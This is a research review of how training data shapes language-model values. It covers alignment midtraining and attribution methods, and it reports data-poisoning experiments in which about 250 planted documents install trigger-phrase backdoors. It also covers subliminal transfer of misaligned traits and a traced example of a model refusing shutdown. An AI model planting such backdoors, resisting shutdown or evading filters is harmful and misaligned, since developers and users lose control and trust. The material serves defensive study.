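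Ordinary post-training data is a strong alternative to these methods. The same team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant declined to misbehave in scenarios very like the test, and the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed the ethics of the choice, it fell to about 3%. Three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a *user* facing a dilemma worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning on chats effectively gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash positive traits that held in unfamiliar situations.

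### Whether the effect survives reinforcement learning

Modern models go through a lot of reinforcement learning after midtraining, and the two largest companies to publish on this reached different conclusions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three copies then had the same reasoning training, without safety training that could have confounded the comparison.

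On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps and much better scores overall. The difference disappeared as the tests became less like the documents. In chat tests, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents mostly scored about the same, and both did as well as or better than the third model. On agent tests, which included tests for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

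OpenAI suggests that documents portraying AI as either aligned or misaligned may make alignment more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour in later training. This would also fit the surprisingly good score of Tice and colleagues' model after it was trained on misaligned examples. If OpenAI is right, it matters more that the documents are about alignment than whether the AI in them behaves well.

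Kutasov and colleagues reported in May that their gains lasted through reinforcement learning. They trained several versions of a smaller Claude model, some with the constitution documents and some without, and then applied reinforcement learning to all of them. The versions trained with the documents did better before reinforcement learning and continued to do better on tests of how they act as agents, their knowledge of the constitution and their general alignment.

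The experiments differ in at least two ways that could explain this:

| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | Explanations of a constitution, and stories | Scenarios in which an AI picks one of two actions |
| What reinforcement learning rewarded | Avoiding harm | Correct answers in mathematics, coding and reasoning |
| Tests of agents afterwards | Lasting improvement | No clear difference |

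Both results can be true. Reinforcement learning that rewards harmless behaviour pushes the model in the same direction as the documents, so it is a fairly easy test of whether their effect lasts. OpenAI's training neither rewarded nor penalised the behaviour in question, which is a harder test, but OpenAI used documents that another group had written for a smaller experiment. Neither company varied the documents and the later training separately. For now, the pessimistic reading of OpenAI's result seems safer for developers, because much reinforcement learning rewards only success at a task.

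### Small amounts of conflicting data

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied the interaction with later training more closely. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. Under a set of rules called the Charter, each run goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, regardless of cost, with further rules for ties. The rival motive, Coin, is to hire the cheapest crew.

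They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents that favoured one motive or the other. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on documents about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about Coin chose profit 92% of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined which motive the model learned from examples that fit both.

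The researchers next replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones where the motives conflicted and the clerk went against the documents. The first model then followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. But in conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the Charter about as much as before.

The reversal is not very surprising, because the 164 examples were the only evidence about which motive should win, and they all agreed. The other 98% of the assignments contained no information about it. Even so, the 190 million tokens had given the model only a default, which direct examples could easily replace. A developer whose post-training occasionally rewards the wrong motive by accident could lose the benefit without noticing.

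The documents were also a poor substitute for demonstrations. The Charter has seven clauses, and in another experiment the fine-tuning examples illustrated five of them. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the team replaced documents that showed an AI following the two clauses with documents that only described them. In a separate experiment with an invented version of Python, fine-tuning models on some of its rules made them follow the other rules less.

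Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, the Charter documents made a 34-point difference after supervised fine-tuning but only an 8-point difference after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing often discussed the Charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

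Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and a shipping clerk in an invented world is very different from an AI system with a reason to deceive people. They also expect companies to have better recipes than the public ones they followed. But several of their conditions, such as slightly inconsistent examples and rules that nobody demonstrated, must be common in real post-training.

Further training on unrelated data can remove the effect, at least in a small experiment. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 documents linking AI systems with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The comparison favours the documents because they supplied 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage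 disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals.

### Installing a character from the start

If values added late in training are easy to displace, adding them earlier might help. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) tests this with 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. About a tenth of the documents have attached reflections, written in the first person by an imagined assistant with a fixed set of values. These reflections add only about 0.55% to the training text. Post-training used conversations in which the assistant spoke in the same voice.

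Some models were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and others only in midtraining. Both groups were better than ordinary models at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers. The early group was also better at following the constitution the reflections were based on, and it chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections. The late group was barely better than ordinary models on either measure. In the dilemmas, the early group did 19 points better than the late group. In smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training, the gap was about 4 points, so small experiments may underestimate the effect of this kind of intervention.

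Tice and colleagues found that a late start worked about as well as an early one. The two results may be compatible if late documents are enough to change choices in situations that resemble the documents, but only long exposure changes choices in unfamiliar situations. This is speculation, since the studies used different kinds of text and different models. Both also relied on choices between written options.

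Some effects of the early training survived post-training. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model with early reflections still cited that article about a fifth as often as usual, while an ordinary model never did. But the early training improved performance on the dilemmas only when post-training used the matching voice. Further training on chemistry texts weakened every model's values, though the models with early reflections kept their lead. Mixing in 5% safety examples restored most of what all the models had lost. The team did not test reinforcement learning, so it is still unclear whether an early start would solve the problem OpenAI found.

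### Preparing a model for bad training data

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky medical advice, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on text about well-behaved AI did not prevent it.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used a more specific kind of document. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, then trained the model on 300 million tokens of text explaining that AI systems may misbehave in a research setting marked by that token and behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the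 same prompts but not the documents. On broader tests, misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%. Harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still appeared without the token.

The method did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Even without the token, prompts that resembled those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour. A much simpler precaution worked at least as well. The researchers skipped the documents and told the model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that gives harmful advice, and it behaved better once they removed that instruction.

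### What the developer has to know

The experiments partly support the idea that a developer who adds text needs to know only what was added. When Tice and colleagues added the aligned documents to a corpus filtered to remove text about AI, the model made misaligned choices 4% of the time, compared with 9% when they added the documents to the unfiltered corpus. After post-training, the rates were 7% and 9%. Filtering first helped a little, but a developer could skip it and keep most of the benefit.

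The added text can also be short enough for people to check. One person could read the 41 million tokens that Li, Wichers and colleagues used for most of their tests in about a year, and Anthropic's 14 million tokens of stories in about four months. But the 5.5 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues spread through training would take one person nearly 140 years.

A developer still cannot tell what a model will learn from the added text just by reading it. Training on misaligned examples sometimes produced better models, and the models trained on false biology documents in *Deep Ignorance* did not learn false biology. A developer has to test the finished model, and interviewing it is not enough, because a model can endorse the Charter and then ignore it.

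The developer also has to know what the model will be trained on later. In the shipping experiment, the fine-tuning data mattered more than the midtraining documents. Fine-tuning data is much easier to check than a pretraining corpus. If 2% of the examples conflict with the intended values, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewer still has to recognise the conflict, but in this experiment such an example would have looked like a clerk sensibly choosing the cheaper crew.

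*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises the more speculative worry that capable models may recognise the added documents as fabrications, since nothing else in the corpus refers to them, and come to distrust the people who made them. A reply posted under it points out that developers don't need to deceive the model, because the documents could say openly that they are synthetic stories meant to give it a good start. The reply also cites a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little or no difference to how well this kind of training worked. More capable models may be more discerning, but a developer could check by training one copy of a model on labelled documents and another on unlabelled ones, then comparing how they behave.

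## Attribution studies: tracing behaviour back to training documents

With training data attribution, a developer starts from something a model already does, such as pleading to stay switched on, and looks for the training documents that made it more likely. Retraining the model without each document in turn is impractical, so attribution methods estimate the documents' effects from the existing model. When filtering, labelling or adding text, by contrast, a developer first decides what kind of text matters and then tests the resulting model.

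### The influence function

Let θ be the model's parameters and L(z, θ) its loss on a training document z. Let f(θ) measure the behaviour, usually as the log-probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt. The influence of the document on the behaviour is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the document's loss. It gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss on that document rises as the parameter increases. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the parameters the opposite way, which is the reason for the minus sign.
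- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves. Where it curves sharply, the other documents hold the parameters firmly in place and one document can barely move them. Where it is nearly flat, the same push moves them further. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, makes this adjustment.
- ∇f(θ) is the gradient of the behaviour. It converts the shift in the parameters into a change in the probability of the answer.

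A positive influence means that giving the document more weight makes the answer more likely. The predicted size of the change is the influence multiplied by the change in the document's weight. In a corpus of N documents, adding a second copy changes the weight by 1/N, and removing the document changes it by −1/N.

Suppose, for example, that a model has one parameter, θ, and its task is to estimate the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on each number x is ½(x − θ)², and the average loss is lowest at θ = 4. If the behaviour is the estimate, ∇f is 1. H is also 1, because each number's loss has a second derivative of 1. The gradient for the number 10 is θ − 10 = −6, so its influence is −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6. Removing it changes its weight by −¼, so the formula predicts that the estimate will fall by 1.5, from 4 to 2.5.

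The true answer is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The formula falls short because it keeps the old value of H. Removing one of the four numbers also removes a quarter of the curvature, and dividing −1.5 by the remaining ¾ gives −2, the correct change. With a million numbers, this error would be about one part in a million, so it is negligible when removing one document from a large corpus, but not when removing a tenth of the corpus at once.

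Influence functions make more serious errors on neural networks. The toy model reaches its single best value of θ exactly, but a network has many equally good settings and its training stops before it reaches any of them. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly for neural networks. Their method instead estimates how the finished model would change if the document's weight changed but the parameters and outputs had to stay close to their current values. They expect it to miss a document's part in any large reorganisation of the network during training.

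### Making the calculation affordable

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The Hessian of the largest would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, so they used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes each with a few small tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact Hessian has a trillion entries, while EK-FAC needs about three million.

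Computing gradients for every document in a corpus takes about as much work as pretraining, and a simple approach repeats that work for every query. Grosse and colleagues sometimes used a keyword search to choose 10,000 candidate documents and computed gradients only for those. This saves a great deal of computation but misses any influential document that shares few words with the answer. Alternatively, they compressed the gradients of many queries until hundreds fitted in memory, then compared each document with all of them at once. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

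Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched an entire corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4 and computed a gradient once for each of the corpus's 365 million documents. They divided each entry in the gradient by its typical size so that a few unusually active parameters would not dominate. They then reduced each gradient's billions of entries to 65,536 by random projection, which replaces a long list of numbers with random weighted sums and roughly preserves how similar two lists are.

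The method, TrackStar, then applies an approximate Hessian, which also reduces the weight of whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template. It scales every list of gradient values to the same magnitude, because long or repetitive passages have large gradients and would otherwise come up for every query. A document's influence score for a query is the dot product of their two lists. The stored lists took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, Marin's corpus would need about 4,500 terabytes, but the developer would have to build the index only once for each model.

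The software has since improved. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using only four graphics processors. Each speed test scored 512 passages of 512 tokens, about 260,000 tokens in total. The calculation fits on this hardware, but searching trillions of tokens with a model of that size would take vastly more computing time.

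### What the influential documents look like

In one of Grosse and colleagues' queries, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew why they cannot stay. The next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert who encounters a snake.

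This result is relevant to the hypothesis that stories about AI teach models to behave like the AI in the stories. Grosse and colleagues found that passages showing or describing similar behaviour were the main influence on this kind of role-playing, which suggests imitation rather than sophisticated planning. But a blocklist for text about AI, like the one Tice and colleagues used, would remove the scene with Hal and keep the passage about the man in the desert. The evidence is also indirect, because the researchers took the answer from a fine-tuned assistant but traced its sources in a model that had only been pretrained.

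Influence was usually spread over many passages, so deleting the ten most influential documents would probably change little. Word order mattered more than expected. A passage had a significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer.

Chang and colleagues studied simple facts, where a passage's relevance is easier to judge. They gave the model 5,415 prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country" and retrieved the top ten passages for each correct answer. They compared the results with those of two other methods: BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, and Gecko, a model that matches text by meaning.

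One check on the passages used another model to judge whether each one stated the fact. A second check measured how much the probability of the answer rose when the finished model was trained for one more step on each passage.

| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
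| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model's answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

Many influential passages support a guess rather than state the fact. The model correctly predicted that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the most influential passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model had apparently associated the name with Ethiopia. When the model was asked for a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other results were noise. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about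 comics.

The extra-training test favours TrackStar because TrackStar's score uses the finished model's gradients to estimate almost the same thing the test measures. The test measures what the model would learn from a passage now, which may differ from what it learned from that passage during pretraining. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learned some very common facts so early that the gradients for those facts have since shrunk.

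As models grew and trained for longer, the documents that influenced an answer were more often the ones that stated the fact. Where the two still differ, topic filters are limited. A filter that removes every page stating a fact still leaves pages from which a model can guess it, such as the biography of a professor in California, which a reviewer would be unlikely to flag.

### Matching text without estimating cause

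*OLMoTrace* also connects outputs to training text, but only by matching their wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes how it works. The tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. A program can find any phrase by repeatedly halving the section of the list it has to search, so a trillion entries take about 40 steps. The tool finds the longest matching passages and ranks their source documents with BM25.

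OLMoTrace's search for matching text needs no gradients or even a copy of the model, but it can't show that a matching document caused the output. It also misses sources whose wording differs. One code study tested this by renaming variables and functions in program snippets and then searching for the originals. OLMoTrace beat a method called HST on snippets of 7 tokens, but scored 30 to 45 points lower than HST on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because every new name broke the match.

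*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same kind of search on moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B, an open model. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's written reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference. Still, the matches provide little evidence about where the judgement came from.

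### Comparing the estimates with retraining

The best test of an attribution score is to change the training data and see how the model changes. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* for methods that follow a model through its training steps. They left one example out of one step, repeated the rest of the training, and measured the effect on the finished model. They calculated the rank correlation between the methods' estimates and the measured effects.

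The largest error Deng and colleagues could correct came from existing methods' assumption that models are trained with plain gradient descent, in which each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient. Developers mostly use AdamW, which also scales each parameter's movement using running averages of earlier gradients. Accounting for this raised the correlation from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, a small older model, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

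The remaining error grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and with the number of training steps after the example. Both models were already pretrained and received only further training. In a full pretraining run, tens of thousands of steps may follow a document, so estimates for documents used early in the run are probably much worse.

The kinds of text that influence a model may change during pretraining. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) examined 18 pretraining runs, each with 154 saved copies of the model, and measured how far each example moved the parameters towards their final values. Literature contributed relatively more early on, and science and technology more later. The measure isn't tied to any behaviour, so it can't show what the models learned from the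 literature. But the finding suggests that a method that uses only the finished model could underrate text that had its effect early in training.

### Planting facts with a known source

Researchers can also test attribution on invented facts, whose source documents they know. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about fictitious functions that always return the same value and fictitious rules for sorting objects into queues. The model could have learned the answers only from those documents. The paper scored attribution by recall, the share of a fact's *n* source documents that ranked in the top *n*.

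Some methods did much worse when more documents stated the same fact. TRAK, an earlier method that also uses random projection, had a recall of about 0.9 for facts stated in one document, but below 0.1 for facts stated in 50. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. When the researchers added documents that imitated the form of the question but concerned other functions, TRAK's recall fell almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, partly because each invented function had a distinctive name. The harder versions of the test are more realistic, because web corpora repeat most facts and contain many lookalike pages.

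The study attributes much of the failure to two causes. The evidence in a document is often only a few tokens long, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. Standard training loss also gives each token a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. When the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the key word with 99% probability, that word gets only a hundredth of the weight it would have without this factor.

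The researchers removed the 1 − p factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, this raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. To check the changes, they deleted the top-ranked documents from a fact-tracing dataset that *TRAK* (2023) had also used, retrained the model, and measured how many facts it lost. Accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original scores and by 40% without the 1 − p factor. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%.

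These are large gains from simple changes, which suggests that earlier attribution results could be quite unreliable. The new scores come from fine-tuning experiments with one-token answers, so they may not carry over to pretraining. Chang and colleagues had already found that a small test can be badly misleading. When TRAK ranked about 300 candidate sentences, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, roughly equivalent to placing a correct sentence second or third. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, it was 0.001.

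### Disagreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and used every method to score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, separate embedding models or shared words.

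Methods from different families mostly ranked documents differently. Rankings from gradients and from embedding models were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth also tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and those based on embedding models.

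The study measures agreement, not accuracy, so it can't show which family of methods is right. But it does make any single method's list of the training documents behind a behaviour hard to trust. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For example, a company accused of training on an author's books could look for a method that gives those books a low score.

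### Using attribution to reduce toxicity

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence functions could find the text that makes a model toxic. They first trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, scored each document's influence on a set of toxic continuations, deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model. Deleting up to a tenth of the data reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting text.

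Documents often scored high because of punctuation and common words, so Coalson and colleagues subtracted each token's influence on harmless continuations from its influence on toxic ones. They looked for documents with many high-scoring tokens and selected those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus. If they only left these tokens out, the model might still learn from the remaining toxic text, so they trained it to make the selected tokens less probable.

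The table gives results for a model with 1 billion parameters. The second column is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Perplexity | Last word of a passage predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59% | 18.7 | 51% |
| Blocklist | 45% | 18.5 | 50% |
| Toxicity classifier | 36% | 18.6 | 49% |
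| IF-Guide | 7% | 22.2 | 46% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than either filter, but perplexity rose by 19%. Steering the ordinary model's word choice during generation, without changing its training, reduced the share to 14%.

The table does not show that attribution finds toxic text better than a classifier does. The filters deleted whole documents, while IF-Guide penalised individual tokens, and the penalty may account for much of the difference. A fairer comparison would apply the same penalty to tokens chosen by a classifier. IF-Guide also relied on a classifier, which both chose the toxic examples and measured the results. Reusing one classifier does not fully explain the improvement, though. When a different classifier was used to detect subtler toxicity, the toxic share was 56% with ordinary training, 41% with the classifier filter and 23% with IF-Guide.

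One of Coalson and colleagues' tests suggests that their model learned to suppress toxicity, which casts doubt on their conclusion that their models avoid toxic concepts entirely. They calculated the difference between the model's average internal activity on toxic and harmless prompts, then shifted its activity along that difference while it generated text. Shifting it one way had no effect, but shifting it the other way produced a toxic continuation for every prompt. Someone who has the model's parameters could therefore reverse the suppression.

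The method also works on a finished model. Coalson and colleagues took a model with 2.8 billion parameters that EleutherAI had pretrained on the Pile and trained it further on their own scored web text. Training on about 400 million tokens, which took 0.13% of the compute used in pretraining, substantially reduced toxicity with very little loss of fluency. They did not have to trace anything in the Pile, so a developer can use attribution on a small, known set of text to correct a model whose original corpus is inaccessible.

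Scoring a billion tokens took 145 processor-hours with a 1-billion-parameter model. Switching to a 160-million-parameter model and reducing computation in other ways cut this to 7.5 processor-hours, and the smaller model chose tokens about as well. Coalson and colleagues say the method is not yet practical for the largest models and corpora. Even so, at the faster rate, a thousand processors could score Marin's 25.25 trillion tokens in about eight days. It is still unclear whether such a small model can replace one a thousand times its size.

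### Comparing attribution with simpler selection at equal cost

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should use attribution to discover rules, not to rank documents. A ranking applies only to one model and one corpus. But if the influential documents share some property, a developer can build a simple filter for that property and apply it to new data without calculating more gradients.

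Attribution studies also distinguish the effect a document has already had from the effect that more text like it would have. A model may need arithmetic exercises early in training but gain nothing from them later, so giving extra weight to the examples that were most influential in the past could waste training time.

The paper by Matlin and colleagues reports no experiments, but it proposes a test that could refute their idea. The test applies a rule discovered through attribution to a corpus that played no part in its discovery, and compares it with simpler selectors such as classifiers. Every method gets the same total compute, including any spent on discovery. If attribution used 150 processor-hours, the team with a plain classifier could spend another 150 on training or on trying other filters. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if the rules do not outperform the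 simpler selectors in this test.

IF-Guide has not passed this test. As Matlin and colleagues point out, its selected tokens worked for models of several sizes, but always within the same sample of web text. No one has shown that it beats a token classifier like Rathi and Radford's after accounting for the compute needed to calculate influence. Computing a gradient takes about three times as much compute as running a model of the same size over the text, so attribution would have to find something that a classifier misses. The passages that Chang and colleagues found suggest that it sometimes can.

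### Faults that someone has already noticed

Influence functions require the training text and the model's parameters, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. They also require an observed behaviour to trace, because each score measures a document's effect on a particular output. A developer can use them to investigate an unexpected fault found in testing, but not one that nobody has seen. Fixing every traced fault would therefore not justify certifying the corpus as safe, and Bender and colleagues' objection about unnoticed harms remains unanswered.

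Even when a fault is known, attribution may miss some of the documents that caused it. In the tests with invented facts, standard EK-FAC missed more than half of the source documents when there were 50. Deleting everything it found would have left enough documents to teach the model the same facts again.

The list will also include documents that seem unrelated to the fault. Some will be noise, like the podcast about comics, and others will be real influences, like the man in the desert. Reading them may not be enough to tell the two apart, especially since some traits can pass into a model through text that shows no visible sign of them. Matlin and colleagues recommend a limited trial before any large run, such as changing the suspect data near the end of training and measuring whether the behaviour changes.

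## Poisoning and trait-transfer experiments: harm that inspection does not reveal

The experiments with imperfect labels suggested that filtering still works when it misses a fair amount of text about medicine or biology. That is less reassuring if someone planted the missed documents, or if a reader could not see the harm in them. Researchers have tested both cases, mostly with small models and fairly harmless flaws.

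### A few hundred planted documents

Data poisoning means planting documents in a corpus so that the trained model acquires a chosen flaw. Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. In Marin's corpus, 0.1% would be almost 19 million documents, more than most attackers could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned documents in a corpus matters. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. The model wrote gibberish after the phrase and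 normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text, but this did not noticeably protect it. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Ordinary text also contains no evidence about what should follow the trigger phrase, so training on more of it probably does little to weaken the response the model learned.

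The same pattern held for a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. It also held when researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended far more on the number of planted examples than on whether the model saw 1,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

In the earlier example, a filter with 95% recall missed 5,000 harmful documents, 20 times the 250 this attack needed. But if a filter recognised planted documents equally well, only about 13 of the 250 would get through, and the attack failed even with 100. The attacker would have to plant about 5,000 documents to get 250 past the filter. However, developers train filters to find harms they already know about, and an attacker can choose a different one.

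Random sampling would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents in a corpus the size of Marin's. The obstacle here is rarity, since someone who could read the entire corpus might notice the same odd phrase in 250 places. Standard tests of the finished model would not help much either, because the poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model scored almost the same on them as the clean one.

### What later training did to the backdoors

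Further pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly, and fine-tuning was more effective. After training on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the 6.9-billion-parameter model almost never switched languages. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers had poisoned during fine-tuning, only 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

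This test favoured the developer because the examples countered the exact behaviour that had been planted. Ordinary safety training would probably include examples against complying with harmful requests, but a developer might not think to counter a more unusual flaw. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study in which backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived post-training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. They say they have not shown that their own attacks would survive realistic post-training.

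The demonstrated attacks are narrow. A model that writes gibberish after a strange phrase is a nuisance, but nobody knows whether 250 poisoned documents could teach an AI agent to take a harmful action in a particular situation. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as the corpus grew, but the largest corpus in the experiment was about 1% of the size of Marin's, so applying this result to current models is an extrapolation. Still, developers can't assume that a larger corpus will dilute an attack.

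### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect that even a perfect reader would miss, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment with an open Qwen model:

1. They instructed one copy of the model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as wolves.
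2. The teacher continued lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second copy, the student, trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on lists of numbers with no apparent connection to wolves, the student mentioned them in up to 50.4%, depending on the training settings.

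Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that traits can pass through computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers. The 2025 team found that both animal preferences and misaligned behaviour could transfer.

### Why a shared starting point matters

The original explanation assumes that teacher and student start with the same parameters, θ. Suppose that acquiring the trait moves the teacher a short distance Δ, to θ + Δ. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each part of the output changes with each parameter. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ shows whether the student is moving towards the teacher:

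Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

This can't be negative, whatever the input. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move the student in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. If the student has different starting parameters, its J is different and Δ no longer points from the student to the teacher, so the argument doesn't apply.

The proof covers only one small training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested many steps with a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Besides an output for each of the ten digits, the network had three outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised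 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

About 78% of the student's training steps had a small component in a direction that improved digit recognition. When the researchers removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the meaningless outputs just as well. The small overlap between the two tasks was therefore enough to transfer the ability.

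Blank and colleagues found that instructing a teacher language model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction, much as steering does, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing the numbers the student would train on, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which may be why a teacher has less effect on an unrelated student.

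### How far the effect reaches

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. They observed it when training with LoRA, a method that keeps a model's parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones, but it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also largely disappeared when the general instruction at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. Because pretraining adjusts all the parameters, the first result would make subliminal learning mainly a concern for later fine-tuning.

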